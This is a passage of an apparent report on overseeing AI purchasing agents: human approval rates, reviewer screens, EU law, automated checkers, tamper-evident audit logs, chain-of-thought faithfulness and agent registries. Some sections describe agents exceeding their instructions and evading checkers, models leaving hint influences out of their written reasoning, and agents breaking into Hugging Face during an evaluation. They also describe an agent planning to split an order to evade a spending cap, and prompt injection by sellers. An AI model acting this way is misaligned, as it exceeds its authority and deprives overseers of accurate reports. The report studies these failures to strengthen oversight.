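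Yan's figure is almost the same as the 60% assumed above, but Anthropic's test is more like the firm's situation. Over a third of the actions in Yan's study were unrequested, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. The firm's reviewers would see one bad order in 200. If they caught only 13.6% of errors, a $6 check would save money only if a bad order lost the firm more than about $8,800. The firm already caps orders at $5,000, so requiring approval based on price alone would never be worthwhile.

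People also turn approval off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of problems with agents and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, actions went ahead automatically, in some cases because users had allowed everything to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, users were asked to approve a command without an explanation of what it would do.

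People may review an agent's requests more carefully if it asks for approval less often. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests to carry out a single action but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Part of this gap must arise because most single actions are harmless and people like to revise plans. But the gap also suggests that an employee would pay more attention to one purchasing plan for the week than to 2,333 separate orders.

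The firm can estimate its own d, the share of faulty orders its reviewers stop, by copying Anthropic's method. Each month it could put 20 fake orders with known errors into the approval queue, with software that prevents them from reaching a supplier. If reviewers stopped eight, the estimate would be 40%, though with so few orders the true figure could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. Several months of results would narrow the range.

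### What the reviewer needs to see

An approval request that reads "4 boxes of toner, $1,600, approved supplier" gives the reviewer almost nothing to check. If the office asked for cyan and the agent chose black, the request would not show the mistake. It also would not show a problem if the firm told the agent to buy only returnable goods and the supplier's terms, which the agent retrieved several steps earlier, rule out returns on this batch.

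Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much a better screen helps. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each from a simulated agent, covering email, documents and procurement. Half the requests broke the user's instructions, often in a way that was clear only from earlier steps. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| Screen | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
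|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last screen contained the same facts as the third, but it linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect in one place. People using it were faster and approved fewer bad requests, but the study was too small to rule out chance as the reason they approved fewer. It didn't help with violations that depended on several earlier steps, where people approved 7 of 30 bad requests with either screen.

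For a purchasing agent, these results suggest that a request should show:

- the terms, including the exact product, quantity, total price, delivery date, and any renewal or limit on returns;
- the office's instruction in its original words, next to each way in which the order differs from it;
- the reason for the alert, such as "this supplier accepted returns on your last order but not on this one", with a link to the evidence.

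Reviewers know where to look when an alert includes the reason an order was flagged. Without the reason, a reviewer may check the price, find it normal and approve the order. Even with it, the reviewer has to check the other terms, because an order flagged for its return terms may also specify the wrong colour.

The information shown to the reviewer should come from the ordering software's records, not from the agent's account of what it did. If the agent has confused two printers, for example, its account will probably contain the same mistake. Hossain and colleagues took their facts from a separate recorder for this reason. Their screen also described an action's effect without calling it a violation, which left that judgment to the reviewer.

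For the largest orders, the firm could ask reviewers to write down the product and price they expect before they see the agent's choice, though this would be too slow for everyday orders such as toner. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which deciding first reduced over-reliance on AI.

A good screen can also make approval much cheaper. If it brings together everything that a reviewer would otherwise spend 12 minutes finding, and the decision takes 33 seconds as it did in the experiment, the labour costs about 28 cents. With a 0.5% error rate, the smallest loss worth checking for is then:

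| Share of errors caught | Review costs $6 | Review costs $0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $2,000 | $93 |
| 30% | $4,000 | $187 |
| 13.6% | $8,824 | $412 |
| 5% | $24,000 | $1,120 |

The right-hand column is optimistic because it leaves out the cost of building the screen and interrupting people. But it shows a firm may gain more by making checks quicker than by urging reviewers to concentrate.

### Confirmation and objection for consumers

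Article 6 of the European Law Institute's model rules requires the supplier of a digital assistant to use a confirmation model or an objection model, or to let the consumer opt out entirely. The confirmation model requires the consumer to agree before the assistant buys, while the objection model lets the assistant buy unless the consumer says no.

An objection model saves time on routine purchases, but it works only if people read the notices. If a shopper reads half of them in time and spots 60% of the errors in those, the shopper stops only 30% of all errors. Confirmation would stop 60% if the shopper gave each request the same attention, though attention would probably fall over a long series of requests. Objection therefore suits a repeat order of dog food better than a nonrefundable flight.

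Confirming a purchase may also weaken the consumer's protection under article 22, because a consumer who approved the exact terms would find it hard to call the purchase unexpected. This is fair if the screen showed the problem, but much less fair if a no-returns clause was three links away.

European law may already require some human involvement. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, a consumer who orders online must "explicitly acknowledge" the obligation to pay, usually by pressing a button, and isn't bound if the shop fails to arrange this. Busch (2026), in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, writes that it is unclear whether an AI agent can give this acknowledgement or whether the consumer has to confirm separately. An agent that buys through a direct connection to the shop's system may never encounter a button.

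Busch, who helped to write the Institute's rules, wants the law to clarify that an agent can acknowledge payment. He also suggests that protections should depend on the consumer's role. If the consumer reviews each purchase, fairly light disclosure rules may be enough. If the agent buys alone, its design should meet stricter requirements, perhaps including renewed confirmation above a certain value or for certain types of product. A legal threshold based only on price would have the same weakness as the threshold in the previous calculation. Requiring confirmation for nonrefundable travel would probably catch more of the mistakes that hurt households.

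Busch wanted the EU's Digital Fairness Act to settle the main uncertainties. The European Commission proposed the Act on November 11, 2026, along with a directive that would amend the Consumer Rights Directive. Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice abnormal behavior, stay aware of automation bias, override or reverse the system's output, and stop it with a button or similar procedure. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so the article doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. A separate article requires deployers to assign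 oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties, like the Act's accuracy rules, probably do not apply to an ordinary purchasing agent. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight poorly suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

The article lists abilities that any supervisor of a purchasing agent should have, especially the power to stop it, but its main weakness is that it sets no standard for how well oversight must work. It doesn't address what share of errors reviewers catch or limit how many decisions one person may have to review. Awareness of automation bias is a weak substitute, since Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated and most still approved the dangerous command. A provider that had to publish its reviewers' catch rate, measured with errors occurring at a realistic rate, would have a stronger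 reason to improve the screen.

### Oversight at machine speed and scale

The broader argument against human oversight is that it can't keep up with software. An agent can negotiate and accept a contract before anyone has read the first offer. B2C2's 13 cryptocurrency trades took place overnight, when nobody was watching. Firms can also add agents easily, but each reviewer has limited working hours. As requests pile up, people skim them or switch them off, and the firm ends up with a reviewer who catches little but reassures everyone. Yan's results support the last point, since participants reported a high level of control under all three designs even though between 40% and 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead.

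The argument against requiring human approval is strongest for trading, where a price may last less than a second. Most toner orders can wait until the afternoon, and the agent can work on other orders in the meantime. The firm could also handle the number of orders, since one person spending 33 seconds on each could review 333 in about three hours. The more serious problem is that the reviewer may stop paying attention after the first 50.

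One option is to have people review only the orders that need it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a three-stage version in which software first blocks forbidden actions, then automatically allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. The sorting depends on how much damage an action could do and whether it can be undone. The firm's ordering tool already handles the first stage through its caps and approved lists.

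However, someone has to commit to the rules. A second group in Yan's study set their own rules for spending, sending messages, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them. When asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions they had not requested, and the group blocked only about 40% overall. A purchasing manager with a year of order data should find it easier to decide what to allow than a shopper thinking about an imaginary day.

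Automated checkers can also supervise agents. A checker is separate software, often a second AI model, that examines each action before it takes effect. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a checker that receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. A quick first pass flags doubtful actions, then a slower second pass reasons about them and clears most of the false alarms.

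The full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions among 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A purchasing checker could make the same mistake by treating "reorder toner" as permission for a year-long supply contract.

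Anthropic's later experiment directly compared a checker with people. The checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers saw, and its performance didn't decline over long sessions. It stopped 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers stopped only six that it had allowed. Using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

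Other evidence for checkers is more mixed. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the checker. But users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, and another model graded the harm. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, tried 720 times to manipulate Claude models that had the checker and never succeeded. This is only weak evidence that the checker helps, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models without it succeeded only 0.09% of the time.

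Hossain and colleagues' monitor is closer to what a purchasing firm needs, because it compares actions with the user's stated limits and its tests included procurement. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could block actions, the share of unsafe actions that went through fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent, which also completed slightly less legitimate work.

Ambiguous instructions remain a problem for checkers. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an early outside test of Anthropic's checker that found a miss rate of 81% on 128 deliberately ambiguous cases. Many purchasing instructions are ambiguous too. A checker may also share the agent's blind spots if both run on the same model, as Anthropic's AI shopkeeper and its AI "CEO" did.

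Nobody has yet shown that a purchasing checker can match Anthropic's figures of 17% missed errors and 0.4% false alarms. If one did, it would flag about 41 of the firm's 50 bad orders each month, along with 40 good ones. Because more than half of the flagged orders would be bad, a $6 review would pay for itself whenever the loss from a bad order was above about $20. The reviews would cost about $490 a month, compared with $60,000 for reviewing every order.

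Reviewers could still lose much of that advantage by approving bad orders. In a third group in Yan's study, a model decided which actions to allow and which to send to the participant. It sent all seven unrequested actions, and participants approved 46% of them. If the firm's reviewers approved flagged bad orders at the same rate, they would stop about 22 of the 50 bad orders. If the software instead blocked every flagged order, it would stop all 41 of the bad orders it flagged, but 40 good orders would be late or never arrive.

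AI checkers also change who controls the rules. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 permission systems, found that commercial agents tend to offer AI review as the only alternative to constant approval requests, and that users can't always control that review. A firm that relies on its provider's checker should find out what the checker blocks and whether the firm can add its own rules.

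Anthropic doesn't recommend its checker as a replacement for careful human review when the stakes are high. People who review only those cases make fewer but harder decisions, and get less practice at making them. Mateescu argues in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* that repeated delegation can weaken the skills people need to supervise. A purchasing officer who hasn't compared cartridges for two years may not recognise the wrong one. The monthly sample of ordinary orders would help maintain these skills if the people who check it also handle the alerts.

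## Keeping records of what the agent did

When a bad order gets past the reviewers, someone has to work out what went wrong, perhaps months later and with money at stake. They need an audit log that outsiders can check. Agent software usually keeps a log, but outsiders generally have to trust the operator that it is accurate.

A log can help a firm in a claim against the agent's provider or a dispute over what a supplier offered, and it helps the firm fix a fault before it recurs. It rarely gets the firm out of a contract, since proving the agent's mistake doesn't undo the order.

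### What the log has to contain

Suppose an office manager asks for a box of cyan toner from the cheapest approved supplier. The agent pays supplier B $520, although supplier A, also approved, sells the same box for $400. A useful log entry would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and number | November 17, 2026, 10:42:07; order 5,482 |
| Instruction | Office manager, 10:40: "One box of cyan for the third-floor printer by Friday, cheapest approved supplier" |
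| Versions | Exact model version; standing instructions, version 14; ordering tool, version 3.2 |
| Data the agent read | Printer list: third floor takes C-210. Price feed at 10:41: supplier A $400, supplier B $520. Saved copies of both product pages |
| Terms offered | Supplier B: one C-210, $520, delivery Thursday, returns within 14 days |
| Limits in force | $5,000 per order; $160,000 per day, of which $59,300 used; approved list, version 9. Order passed |
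| Tool call | Place order: supplier B, C-210, quantity 1, $520. Result: accepted |
| Approval | Not required below $2,000 |
| Messages | Full text of the order (10:42:07) and of supplier B's acceptance (10:42:09) |

This entry suggests that the model made the error, because the instruction was clear and the agent had both correct prices. If the manager had asked for "the usual supplier", and that was supplier B, the error would have come from the instruction. If the price feed had listed supplier A at $600, the model would have chosen correctly based on a wrong price. The log alone wouldn't show that the $600 was wrong, so someone would have to compare it with supplier A's price list or last invoice.

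The details of the tool call matter most. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on agents' records, lists what an entry for a tool call should contain: the tool, the input format it expects, the values the model supplied, the result, and whatever later used that result. An entry that read only "order placed, accepted" would be useless here. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, leaves the values the model supplied out of its minimum fields.

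Saved inputs and version numbers also let the firm rerun the order. If the agent picks supplier B in one of 50 reruns, the original choice was a rare error, but if it does so in 40, the fault is systematic. The firm needs the copies of the product pages when it suspects prompt injection, because a dishonest seller can delete the hidden instruction as soon as someone complains.

### Making later changes visible

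An opponent will suspect that a firm has edited its own log. The usual protection is a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, which is a short code that software calculates from a piece of data. Changing even one digit of the data produces a different code. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling agents' permissions, uses fingerprints roughly as follows:

1. The software numbers each new entry, so that a missing number reveals a gap.
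2. It calculates the entry's fingerprint from the entry's contents, its number and the fingerprint of the entry before it. In symbols, hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, n, eₙ), where eₙ is the content of entry n and H is the hash function.
3. At regular intervals, the firm lodges a copy of the latest fingerprint with a third party, which records the date.
4. An auditor recalculates every fingerprint from the beginning, looks for the first mismatch, and compares the result with the third party's copy.

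If someone later changes the price in entry 5,482 from $520 to $400, the entry's fingerprint changes and no longer matches the one used to build entry 5,483. An administrator with full access could recalculate every later fingerprint to produce a chain with no mismatches, and then only the third party's copy would expose the change.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) submits fingerprints to a blockchain, but a timestamping service or a public log can do the same job. According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a log that only the operator controls may reveal tampering, but outsiders still have to trust the operator. If the firm submits a fingerprint once a day, an administrator could rewrite up to 333 orders before the next one. Submitting one every hour reduces that to about 14.

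The method proves that nobody has altered the entries since the firm lodged the fingerprint, but not that the entries were true or that the software recorded everything. *Agent Flight Recorder* expressly does not guarantee that every event reaches the log.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem with a coding agent. They added a chain of fingerprints to its log and then made the software record false information as it ran. In 14 runs the software left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain passed its check all 28 times.

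### Why a second record is needed

Records can also omit actions unintentionally. When Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, without modifying it, its records lacked some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 runs. The software had rejected replies that didn't fit its rules, such as those with several tool calls at once, and had recorded neither the replies nor the rejections. The records looked complete, and the researchers noticed the gaps only because they kept a separate record of everything that passed between the software and the model.

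None of the 16 agent frameworks examined (software kits for building agents) kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

Careful readers often miss altered records. When Dai and colleagues made small, well-disguised changes to 115 records, Claude Sonnet 5 spotted 49% of them and wrongly suspected 5% of the unaltered records. Panels of three people spotted 37% and wrongly suspected 10%. In one set of runs, an automatic comparison with a separate record found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. These were programming tasks, but the comparison should work at least as well for orders, where the fields are simpler.

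The purchasing firm already has some records separate from the agent's log, including suppliers' acceptances and invoices and the bank's payment records. Each day its software could compare these with the log to find orders the log is missing, as well as orders that appear only in the log and may have failed or never existed. Suppliers don't know what the office asked for or what the agent read, so the firm needs a record of those from another system, such as the one employees use to submit requests.

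Zhao shows why a log that the agent's own operator writes can't prove a claim such as "a person approved every order above $2,000 in November". If the agent placed a $3,000 order without approval and left it out, the log would look the same as if the order had never been placed. Anyone who reads only the log therefore can't safely conclude that the claim is true. Signatures and fingerprints don't help, because the missing order changes nothing in the log.

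Disproving the claim is easier. One $3,000 order in a supplier's records is enough if the approval records are complete and contain no approval for it. If the firm has lost the approval records for that day, Zhao would treat the claim as undecided and report the loss as a separate failure.

Zhao also warns against letting the agent record approvals of its own actions. In an invented example, an agent's chat window logs that an employee confirmed an email, but the separate server that issues permissions has no record of an approval for that recipient and attachment. The log shows only that someone using the employee's account clicked a button. The purchasing firm's approval system should write its own record, including the exact product, quantity, price and supplier the reviewer saw. That record still wouldn't show whether the reviewer understood the order.

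### The model's written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. If the log for order 5,482 contained the sentence "Supplier B has a 'recommended' badge, so I'll use it", the cause of the choice would seem obvious.

Singapore's working group on liability considered a similar problem in IMDA's hypothetical case of an agent that hacks into a cloud provider while its user, Alice, is asleep. The agent's written reasoning shows that it would normally have consulted her but expected her to be unreachable. This suggests that stricter instructions from Alice would have made no difference, which would help her in a negligence case. But the group doubted that such reasoning always gives the true cause of an agent's actions.

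*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's written reasoning can't serve as an explanation without further checks, and distinguishes several ways it can fail. The worst is when something in the prompt sways the model but its written justification never mentions it. In one experiment the paper cites, researchers slipped an answer into the question, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged using it only about 25% and 39% of the time, respectively. A model can also make a mistake in its written steps but still give the right answer, so the answer is usable but the steps don't explain it. Or it can take a shortcut it doesn't describe, which makes its account incomplete but not necessarily false.

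Newer models still sometimes leave simple influences out of their written reasoning. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) gave 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, science questions with hints pointing to wrong answers. Some hints stated the answer, while others required the model to work it out. They measured how often each model followed a hint without mentioning it, minus how often it chose the same answer with no hint. For simple hints, this difference ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points, with GPT-5.5 the highest. For hints that needed calculation, it fell to 5 points for GPT-5.5 and close to zero for most models. Opus 4.8 often followed the difficult hints but nearly always said so.

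A "recommended" badge is much like a simple hint, so the agent could choose supplier B because of it but write only about B's fast delivery. Comparing three suppliers' discounts and delivery charges takes more working out, so the agent is more likely to write down its real calculation.

An agent's stated decision is a more reliable record than its stated reasons. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) studied two models playing simulated poker. Their actions differed from the decisions they had just stated only 0.7% and 1.4% of the time, but those decisions followed less reliably from their reasoning. If a purchasing agent writes "I will order from supplier B" and then does so, the statement is good evidence that the order was not a slip in the ordering tool.

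All these results may be too optimistic for the newest models. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, report that OpenAI found "a substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its written reasoning. The model can also do many more tasks without written reasoning. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning remained readable and informative, and Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

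The firm may not get the original text anyway. Davies and Bearman explain that developers have reasons to withhold it, since competitors could train models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information.

Written reasoning is therefore useful for deciding what to investigate, but it is weak evidence of what caused an action unless something else supports it. If the reasoning doesn't mention the badge, that proves almost nothing. A passage where the model notes the $5,000 limit and plans to split an order to avoid it is much stronger evidence, especially if the tool calls match the plan. If someone asks the model for an explanation the next day, the answer deserves less weight, because the model may simply produce a plausible story.

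A better test is to rerun the order many times with the saved pages, half the time with the badge and half without it. If the agent chooses supplier B in 18 of 20 runs with the badge and 2 of 20 without it, the badge almost certainly influences the choice, whatever the model writes. This test works only if the provider still offers the same version of the model.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's logging duties, like its rules on accuracy and oversight, probably don't apply to an ordinary purchasing agent. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) describes a July 2026 amendment that delayed the logging duties until December 2, 2027, for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, and until August 2, 2028, for AI in certain regulated products.

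Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that they can record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The events must be relevant to spotting risks and major changes to the system, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring in use. The article sets minimum contents, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification. Providers of other high-risk systems must work out which events are relevant, and nothing in the article expressly requires them to save the terms a supplier offered.

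Article 19 of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* page shows that deployers have the same duty and must also monitor the system. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed could create certain serious risks, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

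American law generally gives a party four years to sue over a sale of goods, so a firm that deletes its logs after six months could be sued when it no longer has a record of what its agent did. Providers must keep technical documentation for 10 years, but that documentation describes the system, not individual orders.

The Act also does little for the parties to a contract. Article 21 lets an authority obtain a provider's logs by making a reasoned request, but it gives no such right to a principal or supplier.

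### Privacy, secrecy and access

A detailed log can contain employees' requests, a salesperson's messages and a shopper's address, so the firm should record only what it needs to reconstruct an order. European data protection law also limits how long it can keep personal data. *AI logging under the EU AI Act*, from datenschutz-notizen, treats the Act's six-month minimum as a baseline for retention, but a firm whose agent isn't high-risk needs another justification for keeping its logs, such as the time limit for legal claims.

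Deleting an entry would normally break the chain of fingerprints. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by encrypting the sensitive contents and calculating the chain from separate fingerprints of them. When the retention period ends, the software erases the encrypted contents but keeps the fingerprints, so an auditor can still check the chain. Someone could still identify a phone number from its fingerprint by trying every possible number, so the software should mix a secret random value with the number before calculating the fingerprint.

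Logs also contain trade secrets, such as the highest price a firm would have paid. A firm in a dispute over one order shouldn't have to show the supplier its records of the other 9,999. It can combine the fingerprints of all the entries in pairs, combine the results in pairs, and continue until one fingerprint is left, which it lodges with a third party. To prove later that an entry was in the log, the firm reveals that entry and about 14 fingerprints, because 14 rounds of pairing are enough for 10,000 entries.

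Storage is a smaller problem. If each order takes 5 megabytes, including copies of web pages, the firm adds 50 gigabytes a month. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, four years of logs would cost about $48 a month to store.

Records are harder to obtain when the provider runs the agent. When a shopper uses Muse, Meta holds most of the evidence about what the agent did. Articles 19 and 26 apply only to logs under a company's control, so a deployer may have little to keep. The provider may also be the company the principal wants to sue. A firm can deal with this before signing up. Zhao advises buyers to ask who writes each record and whether they or their auditor can obtain it. The contract should also cover the format of the records, how long the provider will keep them, and notice before it deletes them.

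Consumers can't usually negotiate such terms. IMDA's working group discussed legal presumptions that would shift the burden of proof. For example, if the provider fails to produce its log, a court could presume that the agent ignored the shopper's instruction. This seems fair, because the provider can save the log cheaply and the shopper may have no other way to prove what happened. The provider could still show that the shopper gave a bad instruction.

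A firm with no log can't prove what a seller's page contained or what its own employee asked for. Some firms may still prefer to keep few records, since a log that shows they ignored earlier errors would help an opponent. Destroying records once a lawsuit is likely is much riskier than keeping few. American federal courts can penalise a party that fails to preserve electronic evidence, and if the party meant to deprive the other side of that evidence, a judge can tell the jury to presume the evidence was unfavourable to that party.

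### Logs that nobody reads

A log can fully record a fault without preventing any bad orders. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. Davies and Bearman report that, according to OpenAI, its system for monitoring the models' reasoning would probably have caught the break-in but wasn't running at the time.

During the purchasing firm's 43-hour price-feed failure, the log would record a series of out-of-date prices. An alarm that goes off when the feed is more than 15 minutes old would alert someone after three or four orders. Other useful alarms would flag two identical orders within a few minutes, or an invoice with no matching log entry. The firm also needs an alarm for when log entries stop arriving, since a broken logger can look like a period with no activity.

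Someone has to respond when the monitoring system raises an alert. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies often offer an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. It recommends specifying who the reviewer is, what triggers an intervention, what the reviewer may decide and whom they contact next. The firm should test this arrangement, for example by feeding the monitoring system a fake duplicate order at night and timing how long it takes someone to pause the agent. The test would also reveal whether someone had switched off an alert, as happened at the exchange in *Quoine*.

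## Registering agents and identifying who stands behind them

A supplier can ask for an agent's log only if it knows who is using the agent. After a year of orders from the purchasing firm, a supplier knows whom to call about a strange one, but when an unfamiliar agent places its first order, the supplier may have only a delivery address and a card number. Registration is supposed to link the agent to a person or firm that is responsible for it.

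People use the word "registry" for at least four kinds of list. Most of the lists in use today serve purposes other than identifying who stands behind an agent, such as stopping card fraud.

| Kind of list | Who enters what | Who can look it up | Harm it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's own inventory | The firm's staff enter each agent's purpose, responsible manager, model version, accounts and keys | Staff and auditors | Forgotten or unapproved agents that can still spend money |
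| A payment network's list of admitted agents | The agent's provider applies, and the network vets the agent | Shops, banks and payment companies in the network | Payments by impostors and by bots with stolen cards |
| A technical directory | Whoever runs the agent enters its name, network address, abilities and public key | Any system that deals with the agent | Impersonation of a known agent |
| A public register required by law | The deployer or principal enters its legal identity and the agent's identifier | Anyone, or anyone with a legal reason | Losses with nobody to claim them from |

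### The lists that exist now

An inventory is the easiest kind of register to set up. The purchasing firm would list its agent, the manager who answers for it, and the accounts and keys it uses, so that someone notices when the manager leaves. *Law at the Speed of AI*, a November 2026 paper that proposes a compulsory registration system called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, suggests that most organisations already contain AI agents nobody approved, though it gives no figures. Products such as Microsoft's Entra Agent ID help firms keep track of their agents, but suppliers can't see these records.

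Card networks keep lists of approved agents, which shops can use. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, requires agents to register and pass verification before they can pay, and replaces the shopper's card number with a token tied to the agent. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol followed in October 2025. An approved agent signs its requests to a shop, and the shop checks the signature against a key that Visa publishes. In both schemes, the company that builds the agent applies for approval, so the shopper doesn't register anything. The shop learns that the network has approved the agent, but it identifies the shopper only from the usual payment and delivery details.

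The Agent Name Service, a technical directory proposed in 2025, would match an agent's name with its address, its abilities and a certificate that other systems can check. The domain-name company GoDaddy has built a version that ties each name to a web domain the agent's operator controls.

A shop can also recognise an agent without any central directory, using a method called Web Bot Auth. OpenAI adopted it for its ChatGPT agent in 2025. It works in three steps:

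1. The agent's operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other on its own website.
2. The agent's software signs each request it sends to a shop. The signature covers the shop's domain name and a short period of validity, and the request shows where to find the published key.
3. The shop fetches the key and checks the signature. An impostor without the secret key can't produce a valid one, and a copied request soon expires.

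The signature proves that the request came from someone with the operator's key. It doesn't show whose instructions the agent was following, and the operator's domain may belong to a company with hidden owners. *Law at the Speed of AI* says more generally that technical protocols can establish that an agent has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it.

No government appears to run a public register of agents that make ordinary contracts. The EU AI Act requires providers of systems in certain high-risk categories to register themselves and their systems in an EU database before selling them, even if a provider has concluded that its system isn't high-risk. Most purchasing agents probably fall outside this duty. If the purchasing firm's agent were listed, a supplier who looked it up would find the software company, not the buyer. China's internet regulator publishes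 lists of algorithms and generative AI services that companies have filed with it, and these also identify the provider.

### What the identifier should refer to

A firm may run five copies of one agent, and a hidden instruction on a web page may mislead only one of them. To deal with this problem, *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes giving an identifier to each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, and attaching information about the kind of system it belongs to. They compare this to aircraft, where each Boeing 747 has its own identity but a design fault concerns every 747.

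Someone deciding whether to deal with an agent could use its identifier to check whether it had a safety certificate. An investigator could use the identifier to find out whom to question after an incident, and anyone who noticed the agent malfunctioning could use it to find out whom to ask to shut the agent down. Chan and colleagues thought identifiers were most worthwhile for systems that make financial transactions or contact real people, which include most agents that make contracts.

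*Law at the Speed of AI* objects that such an identifier shows only that an agent was involved in something. This is a little unfair to Chan and colleagues, since the attached information can identify a responsible person. But somebody has to verify that this person exists and has agreed to answer for the agent, which requires a registry as well as an identifier.

### A separate pseudonym for each relationship

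If a register showed every principal's name in every sale, suppliers would learn a great deal about their customers. At a workshop held by the Center for AI Safety and Gillian Hadfield in August 2026, 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies designed a way to avoid this. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe it in the online publication *AI Frontiers*.

The purchasing firm would register its agent with an independent registry and prove its legal identity. The registry would issue what the workshop called pairwise pseudonymous identifiers, a different code for each relationship. Supplier A might know the agent as 7F31 and supplier B as C920. Neither code would contain the firm's name, and the suppliers couldn't tell from the codes that they had the same customer. Only the registry could connect the codes. Hadfield and colleagues compare the identifier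 to a licence plate, which means little to other drivers but can lead to the owner.

The registry would also hold a profile of the agent, listing the AI models it uses, the tests those models have been through, the agent's provider, the principal's identity, what the agent may do and who authorised it. The agent could choose which of these entries a counterparty sees. A neutral third party would hold the sensitive entries in escrow and release some or all of them through legal process if the agent had caused harm.

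The pseudonym is less useful for buying toner than for buying online services, because the toner supplier needs a delivery address and a name for the invoice. It helps most before the sale, when the agent can ask six suppliers for quotes without revealing that the customer is a bank, so none of them can raise its price for that reason.

Legal process may also cost too much for small claims. If a supplier has to spend $2,000 on a lawyer to obtain the name behind 7F31, it won't do so over one unpaid $400 invoice. A registry could instead write to the principal and reveal the principal's name if the bill is neither paid nor disputed within two weeks. It would still require legal process for larger or contested claims.

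### How a counterparty would check an order

Suppose the purchasing agent sends a new supplier an order for $4,800 of paper, with payment due 30 days after delivery. Under the workshop's design, the supplier's software could check it as follows:

1. It reads the agent's pseudonym, gets the matching public key from the registry, and checks that the signature covers this exact order.
2. It asks whether the registration is still active. A firm that has withdrawn its agent should have cancelled the entry.
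3. It decides what else to ask, based on what the supplier could lose. For a $400 order with payment in advance, it might stop here. In this case the supplier is giving $4,800 of credit, so it asks to see the agent's authority.
4. The registry answers that the agent may order office supplies up to $5,000 and that it has verified the company behind the agent. The software compares this with the order.
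5. The supplier still doesn't know whether the company pays its bills. It asks the agent to disclose the principal's name for a credit check. If the agent refuses, the supplier can ask for payment in advance.
6. It saves the registry's answers with the order, as evidence of whose order it was and what the agent had authority to buy.

The delay for each order would be tiny. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) estimate in *How to Count AIs* that each check of this kind would take 100 to 300 milliseconds. At 300 milliseconds, checking each of the firm's 10,000 monthly orders once would add 50 minutes a month in total.

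### *Amazon v Perplexity*

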